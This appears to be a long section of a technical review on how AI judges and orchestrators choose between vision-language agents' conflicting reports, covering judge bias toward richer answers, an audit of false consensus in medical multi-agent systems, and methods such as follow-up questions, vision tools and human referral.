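The last row largely explains the puzzle. Always choosing the richer answer scores 68% without the image, more than any of the eight judges Zou and colleagues tested with it, the best of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. GPT-4o matched people's choices more often when it ignored correctness than when it tried to consider it. A judge that relies mainly on richness loses little accuracy when the image is removed. When Zou and colleagues trimmed the benchmark until the two kinds of pair were equally common, accuracy with the image fell to around 55%, only slightly better than chance.

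The judges must have been biased toward richer answers, because they were right on only 26% to 39% of the pairs in which people preferred the plainer answer. Those pairs may be harder, but difficulty alone would lower a judge's accuracy only to about 50%.

The benchmarks measure preference, however, and the usual judging criteria include depth and detail as well as accuracy. Choosing the richer of two correct answers is therefore often right on these benchmarks, but it doesn't help an orchestrator that has to name a leaf disease. People can also prefer a plainer answer for reasons other than correctness. GPT-4o's bias may look larger than it is, because GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as richer. All the judges in these tables are older models, so newer ones may be less biased.

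### The bias without the image and at equal length

Informativeness bias was stronger when the judges had no image, by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues also report that image reliance was higher on the pairs where people preferred the plainer answer. They present these as two findings, but they are the same one, because the definitions give

$$\text{IB}_{\text{blind}} - \text{IB}_{\text{sighted}} = \text{IRS}_{\text{plainer}} - \text{IRS}_{\text{richer}}.$$

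The identity also shows how a small overall IRS can hide a larger effect. Suppose the image raises a judge's accuracy by 14 points where people preferred the plainer answer and lowers it by 5 points where they preferred the richer one. Overall accuracy then rises by only about one point (0.32 × 14 − 0.68 × 5), but removing the image would raise the judge's bias by 19 points. Zou and colleagues' description of the judges as nearly blind to images is too strong, because the image may have changed many verdicts, improving some and worsening others.

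Richer answers are usually longer, so the judges might only have been favouring length. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the bias remained, though the judges may also have disliked the repetition that padding introduces.

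Giving every agent the same word limit isn't enough to remove this bias, because the answer with the richer explanation still gets the bigger boost. The apple-leaf agents wrote one-sentence reports, which left little room for one explanation to be richer than another. In systems with longer reports, an agent that admits it can't make out a detail is likely to lose to one that describes it.

### BIRCH, a repair that needs the image

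Judges often choose the wrong answer even when they can produce the right one, so Zou and colleagues first had each judge answer the question itself and compare the two candidates with its answer. This helped GPT-4o where people preferred the plainer answer but hurt it where they preferred the richer one, because GPT-4o rejected correct details that its own answer had omitted.

Their better method, BIRCH, builds the reference text from the candidates:

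1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects its errors and removes unsupported claims, noting why. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the image doesn't show the model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that it can't confirm the model.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps every detail that passed the check.
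3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses one.

| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with the image | All pairs | People preferred the richer answer | People preferred the plainer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. It took about twice as long in a timing test with one of them. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more often than right where people preferred the plainer answer. Sometimes the judge failed to correct an error and copied it into the anchor, and sometimes it chose the richer answer even with a sound anchor.

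A blind judge can't carry out the first step. It could correct a statement that conflicts with general knowledge, but in the leaf dispute it would have no reason to change either report. It would have to put both colours in the anchor or guess between them.

A general description is a poor substitute for the image. Zou and colleagues also had the judge write a caption before comparing the answers, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.8%. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name. These judges had the image as well as the caption. A blind judge relying on a caption would have even less chance of checking a detail the caption leaves out.

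### Answering questions with and without the image

The image can still matter, even though the losses in Zou and colleagues' tests were small. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one, their judges usually became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why VLMs neglect images, reports a much larger gap in an appendix.

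The paper's main method weakens the influence of the text on a VLM's answer. Paruchuri and colleagues collected 79 multiple-choice questions on which this had changed a wrong answer to the right one. In May 2026 they put the same questions to two newer models, with and without the image:

| Model | Matched the corrected answer, with image | Matched it without image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 48.1% |
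| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 44.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 74 matching answers with the image and 38 without it. Part of that gap may come from the settings, because the two sets of calls used different amounts of reasoning and limits on output length. The questions were also unusual, since Paruchuri and colleagues chose only those on which their method had succeeded. They present the comparison as a sign that the corrections are plausible, not as a measurement of how much the image matters. A separate test compared the method's benefit with real and blank images on 771 questions, but the result was inconclusive.

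The two Gemini models also answered the questions themselves, with no agents' reports to judge between. Such reports might have supplied some of the missing visual information or misled the models. The experiment therefore can't show how often an orchestrator would choose correctly, but it does suggest that a capable current model can't work out the answers to many visual questions from their wording.

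For other questions, the wording alone gives a model much of what it needs to answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the pictures and 76% with them. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. A blind judge may get such questions right without the agents' reports, as with the saccharin question in the debate study.

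### What comparing texts can and cannot detect

Suppose a leaf has rust, and two agents wrongly diagnose scab. The first writes: "The spots are orange with reddish rims. Scab causes orange spots, so this is scab." The second writes: "The spots are olive-brown with feathery edges. Scab causes spots like these, so this is scab."

The first agent described the leaf correctly but drew the wrong diagnosis from what it saw. A text-only judge that knows plant pathology can reject that diagnosis and even work out that the leaf probably has rust. The second agent's plant pathology is right, but it misreported the leaf, and nothing in its explanation reveals the mistake. If the judge had to choose the better explanation, it would probably choose the second.

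The same division applies to other faults an explanation might have:

| Fault | Example, in support of scab | Can a text-only judge detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The leaf is unmarked. Its olive-brown spots indicate scab." | Yes |
| Irrelevance | "The leaf has a toothed edge, so it has scab." | Yes, because healthy apple leaves have toothed edges too |
| Implausibility | "The spots are orange, as scab usually is." | Yes, if it knows enough about plant disease |
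| Conflict with another report | One agent reports olive-brown spots, the other orange | Yes, but not which agent is wrong |
| Coherent description of something absent | "The spots are olive-brown with feathery edges, which indicates scab." | No |

Even judges that have the image catch faulty reasoning more easily than false observations. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. In a second version, they also damaged the reasoning. Their baseline judges told the correct response from the version with both errors more than 80% of the time, but did over 10 points worse when only the visual detail was wrong. In that case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 69.5% of the time and Flex-Judge-VL-7B 76.6%.

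When Park and colleagues asked these two judges directly about the visual detail, the judges answered correctly in more than half of the cases they had gotten wrong. Like the judge in the park example, they could see the problem but didn't act on it. A blind judge can't see the image, so it would probably do little better than chance on the same pairs, except where the altered detail sounded odd.

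Invented details often sound plausible. Asadi and colleagues put 200 questions about pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the pictures. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. They suggest that the models draw on general knowledge of what such pictures usually contain. If so, checking for plausibility will be a weak defence, because an orchestrator with similar general knowledge will find the same details plausible.

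This could happen in a working system if an upload fails. The agent would be like Goldman's blindfolded speaker, and its report could look normal. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats a model's failure to use an image as undetectable from its output alone, and looks for it by comparing the model's responses with and without the image.

Better reasoning by the judge can't remove this limit. Suppose one leaf has scab and another has rust, but agent A gives the same report of olive-brown spots for both, and agent B gives the same report of orange spots for both. The judge then receives identical text for the two leaves. If it answers scab with probability $q$ and rust otherwise, its expected number of right answers is $q + (1 - q) = 1$ out of two, whatever $q$ is. A judge that could see the leaves could get both right.

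## What transcripts of medical agent teams show

A transcript can show whether a team of agents gave a wrong answer because no agent ever had the right one, because an agent had it and gave it up during discussion, or because the judge passed it over. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) searched the transcripts of six medical systems for such failures in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it with newer models.

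### The systems and the auditor

Each system gives a multiple-choice question to one or more agents and turns their replies into a single answer.

| System | How it reaches the final answer |
|---|---|
| ColaCare | A decision-maker reads the agents' reviews of a draft conclusion |
| MAC | A supervisor reads the experts' discussion |
| HealthcareAgent | A decision-maker reads a preliminary analysis and several safety reviews |
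| MDAgents | A decision-maker reads the experts' analyses or team reports; easy cases go to a single agent |
| MedAgents | A decision-maker rules after the agents have reviewed a combined report |
| ReConcile | The agents vote, with votes weighted by confidence |

ReConcile has no final decision-maker. For the other five systems, Zhu and colleagues say that the decision-maker reads the agents' text, but don't specify whether it also receives the image. All the models used on image questions can accept images, so we can't tell whether these judges saw the image or worked from the text alone.

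The questions came from three text datasets (MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA) and three image datasets (PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE). Every agent in a team ran on the same model. Teams used GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash for both kinds of question, GLM-4.6V or Qwen3-VL-8B for image questions only, and DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-8B for text questions only. Each combination of system, model and dataset was tested on 100 questions, for a total of 14,400 cases.

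GPT-5.2 read 720 transcripts from a separate collection of 3,600 and noted the errors it found. Two clinicians merged these notes into ten categories of failure. Two clinicians also marked further transcripts independently. Their agreement on 330 of them averaged 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gemini-3-Flash then audited the 14,400 cases. To check its work, Zhu and colleagues had three clinicians each judge 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had passed in every category. A majority of the clinicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flags. They agreed with one another less than before, with an average kappa of 0.63. For three of the categories that concern the final ruling, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.50.

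This check provides little evidence of how many failures the auditor missed. In the category of dropped minority views, for example, the clinicians found no failures among the 20 passed steps, but that is compatible with failures in up to 14% of all passed steps. Gemini-3-Flash also audited teams made up of copies of itself, and may have overlooked errors it was prone to make.

### How often each failure occurred

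The table gives the share of audited cases with at least one flag in each of the seven categories most relevant to choosing between agents. The text and image columns pool the published counts. The last column gives how many of 20 flags the clinicians confirmed.

| Failure | All cases | Text | Image | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reports something the case doesn't support | 16.6% | 5.1% | 28.8% | 13 |
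| An agent writes generic text instead of using its specialty | 42.7% | 46.3% | 39.0% | 12 |
| An agent repeats earlier views without adding anything | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 17 |
| Agents leave a conflict unresolved in discussion | 9.3% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 14 |
| The judge ignores contradictions between supporting claims | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 17 |
| The judge trusts a role or style of writing over the evidence | 28.8% | 13.9% | 44.5% | 13 |
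| The judge drops a correct minority view | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 14 |

Repetition, the most common failure, is also the least informative. It appeared in nearly every case, including on MedQA, where the teams answered correctly about 89% of the time. An agent that repeats a correct diagnosis does no harm unless the judge counts the repetition as new evidence.

Generic text makes that mistake easier. Asked whether a tumour was bloody, an agent in the role of an internist wrote only that the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist". Three such reports under three job titles may look like three specialist opinions. By the auditor's count, the two systems that recruit specialists for each case also chose the wrong specialty for 79% of the PathVQA questions they handled as teams. For one microscope slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

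Judges trusted an agent because of its role or writing style about three times as often on image questions as on text questions. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of trust authority bias. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the title "radiologist" was no evidence that an agent could interpret images better, though it might have prompted the model to look for different things.

A text-only judge could have caught some of the contradictions. On a question about lymph nodes in cancer of the oesophagus, three agents chose the same wrong option but gave incompatible rules for classifying the nodes. The judge dismissed the differences as terminology. Noticing the contradiction would not by itself have been enough to identify the right option.

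Evidence can also disappear between the discussion and the summary. The current audit has no separate rate for this. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), which appears to describe the audit's first version, lists critical information loss during synthesis as one of four failures. It also reports that correct minority views were dropped in 24–38% of cases, compared with 5.1% in the current version. Zhu and colleagues have since changed both the models and the list of failures, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that judges have improved.

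### How one team lost the right answer

One of the published image cases comes from VQA-RAD. The question was whether the ventricles were enlarged, and the correct answer was yes. MedAgents handled it with GLM-4.6V in every role:

1. The radiology agent answered yes. It reported enlarged ventricles and a possible mass effect, meaning that something may be pressing on the surrounding tissue.
2. The cardiology and internal medicine agents answered no and described the ventricles as normal.
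3. The judge noted the disagreement and acknowledged that expertise in imaging was relevant. It chose no because two of the three agents supported it. The team lost the right answer at this step.
4. The system returned no as its final answer.

The transcript clearly shows where the error occurred, but it doesn't give a rule that would have prevented it. Following the radiologist would have worked here, but in another case, a pelvic CT scan, the judge followed the radiology agent against two others, and the auditor flagged that as authority bias. In both cases, Zhu and colleagues would have had the judge recheck the image, which a text-only orchestrator can't do. It would have had only the vote, the job titles and two incompatible descriptions to go on.

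In a PathVQA case, a team of agents was asked whether a picture showed part of the temporal bone. A MAC agent running Qwen3-VL correctly answered yes, but it mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. The agents built on that description in their discussion and all agreed on no before the final ruling, so a judge that received only their final answers would have seen no disagreement.

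### What the count of dropped minorities leaves out

The 5.1% rate for dropped minorities is a share of all audited cases, including those in which the agents never disagreed, so it can't show how often a correct minority prevails. The category also leaves out cases in which the majority rightly overruled a mistaken minority. A judge that always sided with the minority would never make this error, but it could easily be less accurate.

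The count does help show how much a better final choice could have gained. On image questions, ColaCare, HealthcareAgent, MAC and MedAgents together gave 1,061 wrong answers, and the auditor flagged a dropped minority in 270 cases. Even if every flag were correct and every flagged case ended in a wrong answer, those cases would account for only about a quarter of the errors. Most of the others probably came from mistakes the agents shared or from right answers they abandoned earlier. Shared mistakes are especially likely in these teams because the agents are copies of one model. In the apple-leaf trial's third configuration, by contrast, the two agents came from different companies, and most of the errors came from choosing the wrong agent's answer.

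Zhu and colleagues also report that failures become more common in later rounds. Authority bias rises from 35.3% at the first synthesis, where the judge combines the agents' views, to 68.8% at the third. But the first figure covers 4,802 syntheses and the last only 96. ColaCare and MedAgents, which supplied nearly all of these syntheses, start another round only if the agents still disagree. The later figures come from the most disputed cases, so they don't show that judges get worse as a discussion goes on.

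Those disputed cases most closely match an orchestrator's task. At the second synthesis, the auditor flagged that a correct minority view had been dropped in 26% of 153 image cases and 9% of 157 text cases. Judges may find disputes about images harder to settle, but the image cases may also have contained more correct minority views that could be dropped.

### Teams against single models

Zhu and colleagues put the same questions to each model working alone. The table pools the results for the four models used on each type of question.

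| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| ColaCare | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| HealthcareAgent | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| MAC | 68.6% | 80.1% |
| MDAgents | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| MedAgents | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| ReConcile | 68.7% | 78.6% |

Only HealthcareAgent differed from the single model by more than two points, and it did worse. MDAgents' image score is mostly a single-agent result, because the system sent all but 103 of the 1,195 image questions to one agent.

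Across 144 combinations of system, model and dataset, the team beat the same model working alone in 57, tied in 17 and lost in 70. Each comparison has only about 100 questions, so many of these differences could be chance, but there are some patterns. On VQA-RAD, all six systems improved on Gemini-3-Flash alone (69%) and Qwen3-VL alone (61%), but five of the six did worse than GLM-4.6V alone (82%). On PathVQA, teams won only 4 of 24 comparisons. Among the text datasets, they did best on the difficult MedXpertQA, where they won 13 of 24. On PubMedQA, every team of GPT-5.2 agents did worse than GPT-5.2 alone.

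A low rate of flagged failures doesn't show that a system is accurate. Among the systems with a final judge, HealthcareAgent had the lowest rates of authority bias (10.6%) and ignored contradictions (1.3%), but it was the least accurate on both text and images. Its agents may have had fewer chances to commit these failures because they review a preliminary analysis instead of arguing for rival answers.

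An audit of this kind also can't show that a different judge would have done better, because Zhu and colleagues' auditor only observed the systems. Testing this would require giving a second judge the same transcripts up to the point of the ruling and comparing the answers.

### Later studies of agreement

Studies from 2026 support the concern about false consensus, but their medical evidence comes from text questions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) supplies part of the comparison missing from the audit. Agents in the minority with the correct answer lost more often than they changed the group's answer. Agents that agreed too early were more likely to ignore tool results and later corrections, although sometimes the ignoring came first. Teams recovered from errors more often on MedQA, where discussions drew more on evidence, than on ethics questions.

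*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) compares the reasoning of agents that gave the same answer on two sets of medical questions. Debate reduced the contradictions that the paper's automated measures could detect, but the agents' reasoning became less similar in meaning. A judge that looks only for contradictions could therefore mistake a shared answer for shared reasoning. But less similar reasoning isn't always a fault. The paper's categories of low-scoring cases include agents that reached the correct answer by different but compatible routes, and agents that used different terms for the same thing.

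*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that agents answering medical questions agreed more after consulting one another, but their agreement became a poorer guide to when to defer to a person. A builder who relies on agreement for this purpose should record the agents' answers before they talk.

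## Tests of ways to give the adjudicator something to check

An orchestrator that receives only a report from each agent can't check which agent described the image correctly. Trust profiles give it the same numbers for every image, and warnings in its prompt mostly change how readily it accepts any answer. Builders have therefore tried supplying new evidence about the disputed image. Some have an agent look again or run another vision tool, and others show the judge the image.

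### Follow-up questions

*Confidence-Aware Multi-Agent Orchestration for Evaluating Multimodal Rule Compliance*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes an Amazon system from August 2026 that decides whether a product's packaging meets a set of rules. One agent reads the product's catalogue entry and another looks at photographs of the package. Each returns pass, fail or uncertain for a rule, with its evidence and a confidence level. The image agent first describes the package, and a separate step judges the rule from that description alone, so that an expected verdict is less likely to influence what the agent reports seeing.

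The orchestrator works from these reports. When the agents conflict and one is highly confident about something that its kind of data usually settles, the orchestrator follows that agent. If no agent meets that condition, the orchestrator writes a question about the exact point of disagreement and sends it to the agent best placed to answer. That agent then examines the product data again. The system allows one round of questioning.

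In one case, the agents had to check whether a package was sealed. The catalogue entry didn't mention a seal, so the text agent was uncertain. The image agent passed the package because it saw a locking tab and no gaps along the top. The orchestrator asked whether all the other edges were closed too. The image agent looked again and changed its verdict to uncertain, because the photographs didn't show the bottom or the front. About 10% of the rule checks ended as uncertain because neither the catalogue entry nor the photographs showed the relevant property.

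These are the results on 216 products:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text agent alone | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| Image agent alone | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| One multimodal model with all the data | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| Language model that reads both reports once | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Full system | 89.8% | 92.5% |

Compared with the image agent alone, the ordinary orchestrator in the fourth row got three fewer products right, and the full system got 27 more right. The last two rows differ by 13.9 points in accuracy and 10.2 points in F1, which combines precision and recall. Zhou and colleagues credit conflict resolution with a gain of 13.9 points in F1, but that is the difference in accuracy.

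Accuracy is a safer measure than F1 here. The paper describes 100 eligible and 116 ineligible products, but its scores fit a test set with 145 products in the positive class and 71 in the negative class. With that split, a program that always gave the positive verdict would have an F1 of 80.3%.

A gain of 27 products is large, but the questions may not account for all of it. The full system also had the rule about which agent to trust, and the comparison didn't include a version with that rule but without the questions. The two agents also worked from different material, so each could have information the other lacked. Two agents looking at the same leaf have less to add to each other's reports.

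The method also depends on the confidence that agents report. Zhou and colleagues saw agents report high confidence in wrong verdicts, so the orchestrator didn't question those verdicts. If agents were as overconfident as those in the apple-leaf trial, the orchestrator might rarely ask anything.

### Outside tools

*DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to decide which vision tool to run. Three VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ovis2) answer a question about a picture. A text-only model, Qwen2.5 7B, reads their reasoning, identifies the point in dispute and picks from seven tools. For example, the text-only model can call a program that locates named objects if the agents disagree about whether a cat is present, or one that reads text if they disagree about what a sign says.

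The same text-only model then marks whether each agent's answer fits each tool's output. The agents see all of this and answer again, and an aggregator that can see the image picks the final answer. A model without the image can therefore help resolve a dispute, because it needs only the reports to find out what the dispute is about.

The table compares DART with simpler methods. For M3D, a set of medical scans, the researchers added a medical VLM to the tools.

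| Benchmark | Best single model | Debate, then vote | Debate, then sighted judge | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 64.6% | 64.2% | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| MMMU | 60.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| NaturalBench | 80.1% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| M3D | 56.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 57.8% |

On A-OKVQA, withholding the tools' outputs lowered DART's accuracy to 65.7%, about the same as debate with a judge. The tools therefore account for nearly all of DART's lead over debate on this benchmark.

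The tools helped by improving the agents' answers. Before the discussion, the best agent scored 61.3% on A-OKVQA and the aggregator scored 59.4%. Afterward, Ovis2 alone scored 69.2% and the aggregator scored 68.9%. Even with the image, the aggregator never beat the best agent. Similarly, the apple-leaf orchestrator did worse than GPT-4o after the agents had taken a second look.

Removing the object locator lowered the score by 2.4 points, while removing the tool that reports colours and similar features lowered it by only 0.3. That is weak support for using such a tool on a dispute about the colour of leaf spots, but the drop may have been small because questions about everyday photographs seldom depend on subtle colours.

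One wrong tool output could also mislead all three agents at once, because DART instructs them to treat the tools' outputs as factual unless they notice a clear mistake. The share of tools that an agent agreed with was a poor measure of confidence, with an ECE of 0.490, compared with 0.386 for the agents' own reported confidence.

DART took about 33 seconds per question, compared with less than half a second for any one of its agents and 28 seconds for debate with a judge. Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute part of the delay to inefficient code for calling the tools. Running further rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy.

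### Checking each claim against the image

*CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system in which the judge must identify what in the image supports a claim before relying on it. The judge, called the director, is GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max. It receives the X-ray and can call six specialised medical models as tools. For each statement in a tool's output, the director lists the visible signs for and against it and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If a tool reports an enlarged heart, for example, a normal ratio of heart width to chest width counts against it.

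When a rating is low, the director uses another tool with a different design. If the doubt remains, the final report includes a warning about it for the radiologist.

On CheXbench, a benchmark with 11 kinds of task, the system averaged 67.0% with Qwen-VL-Max as director. Qwen-VL-Max alone averaged 60.3%, and CheXagent, the best of the tools with published scores, averaged 61.8%. MedRAX, an earlier system that also combines tools but has no such check, averaged 56.7% with the same director. That is lower than Qwen-VL-Max alone, so adding tools can make a model perform worse.

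On one task, naming the angle from which an X-ray was taken, Qwen-VL-Max was right 86.6% of the time alone and 83.6% with unchecked tools. The full system recovered the accuracy lost to the unchecked tools, reaching 87.7%. But CheXagent was right 97.5% of the time by itself, so the director was overruling a tool it should have followed. With GPT-4o as director, the system scored 74.0%, less than GPT-4o's 79.0% alone.

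The director checks the tools with its own vision, so if it misreads a sign in the X-ray, it may record the misreading as evidence. An independent model or measurement would be a stronger check.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UCAgents*, give the job of finding faults to separate critics. Every role goes to the same VLM, and every role has the image:

1. Two copies answer a medical question without reading each other's work.
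2. If they agree, a third copy reviews their explanations against the image. The system accepts the answer if the reviewer reaches it too.
3. If the first two disagree, or the reviewer rejects their answer, two critics each look for flaws in one of the competing answers.
4. A leader asks each critic one question about its criticism, reads the replies and rules.

No agent may change its position along the way, a rule meant to stop agents from giving in to a majority. With GPT-4, the system scored 71.3% on PathVQA, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4 alone and 65.3% for MDAgents. It cost 4.5 cents per question, against 0.9 cents for GPT-4 alone and 37.5 cents for MDAgents.

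Feng and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system, using an older and weaker model, LLaVA-7B, on VQA-RAD:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B alone | 44.9% |
| Full system | 61.0% |
| Leader asks no questions | 45.4% |
| One critic covers both answers | 56.5% |
| Supporters instead of critics | 53.1% |

Removing the leader's questions eliminated almost all of the gain. Replacing the critics with agents that argued for each answer lowered performance by eight points. This fits the JUPE finding that supporting explanations mostly make judges more lenient.

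A breakdown of the GPT-4 results makes the benefit of criticism less certain. When the first two copies disagreed, the system was right on 61.1% of the questions, 11.6 points more than GPT-4 alone on the same questions. But when the first two copies and the reviewer all agreed, so no critic or leader took part, the system still beat GPT-4 alone by 12.0 points. Something other than criticism must have raised accuracy there, perhaps the prompts or random variation between runs, and it could have done the same on the disputed questions.

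The gains were also smaller for stronger models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the system added 11.4 points to Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and 3.5 points to the version with 72 billion.

### A judge that can see the image

The simplest fix is to show the judge the image. In the plant-disease study from August 2026, Sapkota and colleagues used two small multimodal models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, as judges. They gave each judge the image, each classifier's three most probable diseases with its confidence in each, and background such as the value of the crop.

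The most favourable result comes from 715 photographs that a robot took of tomato plants late in the season. The two classifiers disagreed on 29 of them, and in each case one of the two was right. ConvNeXt, the better classifier, was right on 20 of the 29 (69.0%), and Gemma, the adjudicator, was right on 24 (82.8%). Gemma corrected ConvNeXt on seven images and wrongly overruled it on three. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Several of the 29 photographs may also show the same plant, because they were frames from continuous recordings.

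Qwen did badly on the same photographs. It was right on 53.6% of the disputed images for which it gave a readable answer. On 57 of the 715 images, it was wrong when at least one classifier was right, and on 44 of those, both classifiers were right. Calling Qwen only when the classifiers disagreed would have prevented those 44 errors, but accuracy over all the images would still have been about 97.6%, below ConvNeXt's 98.3%.

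The gain on the public collection is smaller than it first appears, because the 68.5% reported for Gemma leaves out 14 images for which the system could not read Gemma's reply. If those count as errors, Gemma was right on 163 of the 252 images (64.7%), compared with 161 for ConvNeXt and 164 for Qwen.

Sapkota and colleagues recommend limiting an arbiter to the answers the classifiers propose, because overruling both of them almost never worked. The strongest evidence comes from the tomato photographs, where Qwen overruled both classifiers on 54 images and was right once. The public collection is weaker evidence because the 22 images on which Gemma is counted as overruling both classifiers probably include the 14 unreadable ones.

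Larger and more recent judges also miss visual errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, April 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. They took good answers to 600 questions about images and made copies with a planted error, such as the wrong breed of dog or a book on top of a table instead of under it. The judges also received the image.

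When the judges compared the two versions, they failed to choose the good one in 11.6% to 22.8% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. When they scored each answer separately, the planted error left the score unchanged in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases. Giving the judges more room to reason generally made their comparisons worse.

Even the figures for comparisons may be too favourable. Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which the judges should have called ties. The judges instead chose the original in 77.5% to 88.0% of these pairs, almost exactly as often as when the change was a real error. Many of their correct choices may therefore have depended on something other than the error, such as the wording of the original.

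Even BIRCH relies on the judge to notice the errors. For tasks that depend on fine visual detail, Khan and colleagues recommend human review or a measure designed for the task.

### Fixed rules and referral to a person

A builder can also settle disputes by a vote, which needs no extra model calls once the agents have answered. In DART's comparisons, a vote did almost as well as a judge that could see the images. After an ordinary debate, the judge was 1.3 points ahead of the vote on A-OKVQA and 0.7 ahead on NaturalBench. They tied on MMMU, and the vote was 0.3 ahead on M3D. Replacing DART's own aggregator with a vote lowered its accuracy on A-OKVQA from 68.9% to 67.9%.

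Following the model with the best record did better still. All the judges in this table could see the image:

| Test | Model with the best record | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, after DART's discussion | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| CheXbench, best model for each kind of task | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Public plant collection | 63.9% | Gemma 64.7%, Qwen 65.1% |
| Late-season tomato photographs | 98.3% | Gemma 98.9%, Qwen 91.8% |

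For each of the 11 kinds of task, the CheXbench row takes the best published score among Qwen-VL-Max and three of its tools (CheXagent, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med). A fixed rule that sends each kind of task to its best model would have come within half a point of CXRAgent. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because it picks models using the same test results it is scored on. The rule also requires the system to know what kind of task it has.

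A builder with more labelled cases can learn how much weight to give each agent's answer, as Bugaud did. He compared his classifier with the best single model, but not with a language-model judge.

The last option is to pass disputed images to a person. Its possible benefit depends on how often the agents disagree and how often they share an error. On the 715 tomato photographs, the classifiers agreed on the right answer 683 times. If a person ruled on the 29 disputes and was right on a share $h$ of them, accuracy would be

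$$\frac{683 + 29h}{715}.$$

A person who was always right would raise it to 99.6% by looking at 4% of the images. To beat ConvNeXt, the person would need to be right on more than 69% of those images.

If a person settled every dispute on the public collection, they would have to look at 42% of the images, and accuracy could rise no higher than 87.3%. The classifiers gave the same wrong answer on 32 of the 252 images, and a system that refers only disputes would never send those to a person. These limits are calculated, because the study didn't send the disputed images to people.

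### A procedure for one disputed leaf

In the earlier leaf example, agent A diagnosed scab, citing olive-brown spots, and agent B diagnosed rust, citing orange ones. Suppose the builder knows how often each agent confuses the two diseases and accepts a diagnosis once the odds in its favour reach 9 to 1. The confusion rates are the same as in the earlier example of track records.

The steps below draw on separate trials, so the builder should test the whole sequence on labelled leaves before using it.

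1. **Compare the answers in ordinary code (no extra calls).** If they match, keep the shared answer. This would have prevented Qwen's 44 errors on tomato photographs that both classifiers had got right. It does nothing about errors the agents share.

2. **Look up the agents' record for this pair of answers (no extra calls).** The earlier calculation gives odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of rust, which is not enough to stop. The reported confidences play no part. The support for this step is the arithmetic of track records and the small difference between judges and simple rules in the trials above.

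3. **Have a text-only model write a question about the point in dispute (one call).** Here it might write "What colour are the spots?" The question should mention neither diagnosis, because a suggested answer can sway a model, as the search results did in the apple-leaf trial. DART shows that a text-only model can identify what a dispute is about, and the results from Amazon and UCAgents favour asking about one specific point.

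4. **Put the question to a different vision model or a colour-measuring program (one call).** It should receive the photograph but neither report. Suppose it reports orange spots on 80% of labelled leaves with rust and 20% of those with scab. If it reports orange here, and its errors are independent of the agents' errors, the odds rise to 3.5 × 4, or 14 to 1, and the system answers rust. DART's 3.2-point loss without its tools supports this step, but its colour tool contributed little.

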